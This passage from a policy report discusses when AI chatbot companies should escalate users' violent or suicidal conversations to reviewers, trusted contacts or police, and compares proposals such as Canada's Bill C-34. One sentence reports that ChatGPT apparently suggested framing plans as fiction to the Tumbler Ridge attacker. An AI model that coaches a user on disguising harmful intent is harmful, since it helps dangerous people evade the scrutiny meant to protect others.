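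Under the model policy, the case would go to a second reader because the staff reportedly disagreed, and then probably to a threat assessor. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today makes the decision sound clearer than it is. The chat logs due for release on 8 December could make the argument for referral stronger or weaker.

The case of the woman in Bonita Springs is easier. Her first message to Claude, as Dellinger quotes it, was that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right now. She named a target and a time but no weapon, so the chatbot should ask whether she has one, offer her a crisis line and send the conversation to the front of the review queue. She was still making threats almost twenty hours later, when she wrote that she had a new gun, and a call to the police at that point is hard to fault.

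The model policy would change how Anthropic made that call. Her words "I'm done" might have meant she was suicidal, and the police should know that before they arrive. It would also be better for another agency to make the visit, because the deputies who came to her door worked for the office she had threatened.

A hypothetical user, Carl, writes that his mother is poisoning his food and the neighbours are helping her, but he never says he wants to hurt anyone. Software that looks only for threats would miss him, so it should also look for frightening beliefs about a particular person. The chatbot shouldn't agree with the belief or argue about it for hours. It can ask whether he feels safe tonight and whether he has thought about protecting himself, and suggest that he see a doctor.

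If Carl's trusted contact is his mother, notifying her could convince him that she is spying on him through the chatbot, so the reviewer should notify another contact or no one. If he hasn't made a threat, a mobile crisis team might be justified, but a police report probably isn't. If he writes that he has to stop her before dinner, the reviewer should call the police at once, tell them about the delusion and ask them to warn her.

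A novelist writing a murder scene may mention a target, a rifle and a date, and the software will probably flag her. A reviewer who reads the rest of the conversation will find characters, chapters and requests for better dialogue. The reviewer should dismiss the flag and leave her account alone, since she could lose her manuscript if she were banned.

Calling a conversation fiction doesn't show that it's harmless, though, because ChatGPT reportedly suggested that disguise to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Reviewers should look for details that a story doesn't need, such as a real neighbour's working hours or a receipt for a rifle.

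### Who decides, and how quickly

A reviewer whose decision can send police to someone's home should have experience working with people in crisis, such as nursing or crisis counselling, and training in threat assessment. Few people start with both. Lior warns that human oversight of other technologies has proved fragile over time. One likely reason is that reviewers stop reading carefully after seeing many false alarms. A company can check for this by mixing in old cases with known outcomes among new ones.

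A named senior person should also be accountable for escalation decisions. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none identified who was accountable for responsible AI.

No single reader should decide whether to call the police, unless an attack may be minutes away. Even the clinicians in the K-Bench study often disagreed about the same conversation. A second reader should review the case without knowing the first reader's answer, and an outside specialist should settle disagreements. Decisions not to call should also get a second review, since the best-known mistake so far may have been a decision not to call.

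When the company itself is the target, as Anthropic was in San Francisco, an outsider should also decide whether to report the user, because frightened people are poor judges of whether a stranger is joking. Anthropic had reason to be afraid. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* mentions that, days after the user's messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

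Reviewers should read threats against others within an hour, which is OpenAI's target for trusted-contact cases, and within minutes if the user mentions a weapon and intends to act that day. They also need to work nights and weekends.

A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent Zhou's messages to the FBI, and Huxiu says the local sheriff's office received them about six days before his arrest. Much of the time between his first threats and his arrest had probably passed by then. A named contact in each country's police, like the one O'Leary promised Canada, could shorten that delay. That person should be able to check files and pass on a warning as well as send a patrol car.

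What the company sends matters as much as when it sends it. The police need the messages that caused concern and the chatbot's replies around them, so that they can recognize a joke or a role play. They don't need two years of the user's questions about marriage and health, and if they want those, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

Companies should delete dismissed flags after a few months. Keeping them for a while has some value, because several messages together can reveal a risk that a single message doesn't, but a permanent file on everyone who ever wrote something dark would be hard to defend.

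Users should know the escalation policy before they start typing. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that the woman in Bonita Springs was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. One plain sentence during sign-up would help, as would another when a conversation becomes worrying, unless the second warning would speed up an attack. As soon as the danger has passed, the company should tell a reported user what it sent. The user should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. If the report was wrong, the company should tell the police.

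Finally, companies should publish the number of flags, human reviews, notices and police reports for both self-harm and threats to others. They should also publish how often police found the person, how often there was a weapon, a hospital admission or a charge, and how often there was no cause for concern. OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings" in its first safety report, but Rijo points out that the company will decide what counts as meaningful.

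OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI could publish the number of referrals and their outcomes on the same page.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals deal with violence, and they differ mainly on who should set the threshold. O'Leary offered in a letter to work with governments and other companies on best practices for police referrals. That would let companies learn from one another, but they would still set the threshold themselves.

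Danielle Giansante rejects this in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. She wants legally enforceable reporting standards, and compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals. She argues that companies will tend not to act when they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong.

Her comparison with health professionals is weaker than it looks, since Canada's leading case allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a danger but did not require it. The comparison with banks is better, but it also shows the risk of over-reporting. A bank can be punished for missing a suspicious payment and loses little by reporting an innocent one, so American financial firms file millions of reports a year. Those reports go first to financial analysts and don't lead to an immediate visit to the customer.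 Sending as many reports about violent chats straight to the police would do much more harm.

*Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported* proposes something closer to the banks' arrangement. A company would send severely worrying cases to an independent commission, whose trained threat assessors would decide what to do. This would take the decision away from the company without immediately sending armed police, and it's the best of these proposals for a case like Tumbler Ridge. It is less suited to Ben, who has a gun in his car tonight, unless the commission is staffed all night and companies can still call the police directly in an emergency. The article also recommends a clearer privacy law, arguing that the current ambiguity rewards companies for doing nothing.

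Emily Laidlaw, a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, is more cautious about a legal duty. She accepts that Canada could require companies to notify police, but told The Canadian Press (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". In The Logic, she said the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly. Lior's proposed duty is also narrow, but it would cover self-harm, which most of the others leave out.

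Governments have been vaguer. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that companies should escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). That wording is so general that even the managers who decided not to report the account in June 2025 could have agreed with it. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objected that American companies were making such decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them, and asked the government to bring chatbots under its online harms law.

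Bill C-34 would do much of that. It would treat self-harm and threats to others alike inside the chat, which is consistent in this report's sense. For police reports, the bill relies on publishing policies and statistics instead of a duty to act, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Section 56 would let users flag a company's failure to respond to a crisis. Approved researchers could also access some company data. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

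A small amendment to section 58 would make the bill's figures more useful. If companies counted police notices about a risk to "any individual" instead of "another individual", the count would include notices about suicide risk. MediaPolicy.ca reports that the minister says he is open to amendments, but notes that ministers always say this.

Florida's attorney general would rely more on punishment. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes his plan for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. The plan might improve the replies that someone like Ben gets, but it does less to settle when a company should report him, and a company afraid of a fine might report almost everyone.

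Clinicians tend to ask for better access to care. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's children's hospital, told the committee studying C-34 that the government should also make mental health services easier to get. She's right that this matters, because the value of every referral in the model policy depends on the help the person then receives. The policy's rule about trying lesser steps first also comes from crisis work, where counsellors at the 988 Lifeline already follow it.

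### Objections

Civil-liberties groups object that any such policy depends on mass surveillance. In the Epoch Times article, Luke Neilson argues that under C-34 Canadians would have to behave as though someone is always reading. He points out that the Supreme Court of Canada has recognized an expectation of privacy in electronic messages, even when another company stores them. A government statement tabled in the House of Commons in October lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

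The model policy doesn't require software to check more messages than it does now, but staff may read more conversations, especially in cases like Carl's. One safeguard, which Lior expects companies to adopt anyway, is to prevent staff from opening a conversation unless software has flagged it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system that can find people planning a murder can also find people planning a protest. Only a law that limits what companies may search for and report would make that misuse less likely, and people who distrust their government will reasonably want more than a company's promise.

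Police might also receive more reports than they can handle. Reports about violence are unlikely to cause this soon, since ten times OpenAI's current referrals would be a little over twenty a day worldwide. Reports about suicide could easily overwhelm them. If police visited 1% of the 1.5 million users who may show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, they would make 15,000 visits a week, about forty times as many as Meta now requests. A high threshold and a preference for crisis teams are therefore necessary in practice, as well as kinder to Ana.

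Some users will leave for chatbots that nobody monitors, including models they can run on their own computers. Wilkins suggests that, with so many chatbots available, it could already be too late to prevent the next attack planned with one. Careful attackers will probably move first, and no policy at OpenAI or Anthropic will reach them. But many attackers aren't careful, and mass shooters often tell people what they intend. Losing someone like Ana may be more serious. If she moves to a private model because she fears the police, she gets no helpline, no notice to her sister and perhaps worse answers. A company should weigh that risk every time it considers requesting a police visit for suicide.

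In some countries the police may beat suspects, treat a suicide attempt as a crime, or arrest someone for writing angrily about the president, which raises C in the formula. If a mistaken report does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the break-even probability for reporting a threat rises from 9% to 50%. In the worst places it might be higher still, because the police may also do little to protect the victim, which lowers B.

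A company should therefore decide country by country whether it will contact the police at all, take advice from local human rights groups, and publish the list of countries where it will. Where it won't contact the police, it can still offer help in the chat, notify a trusted contact and perhaps warn the person threatened. It also needs to know where its reports end up. OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went to the FBI before it reached Brazil, and a company that sends reports through one government to another can't easily control what either does with the information.
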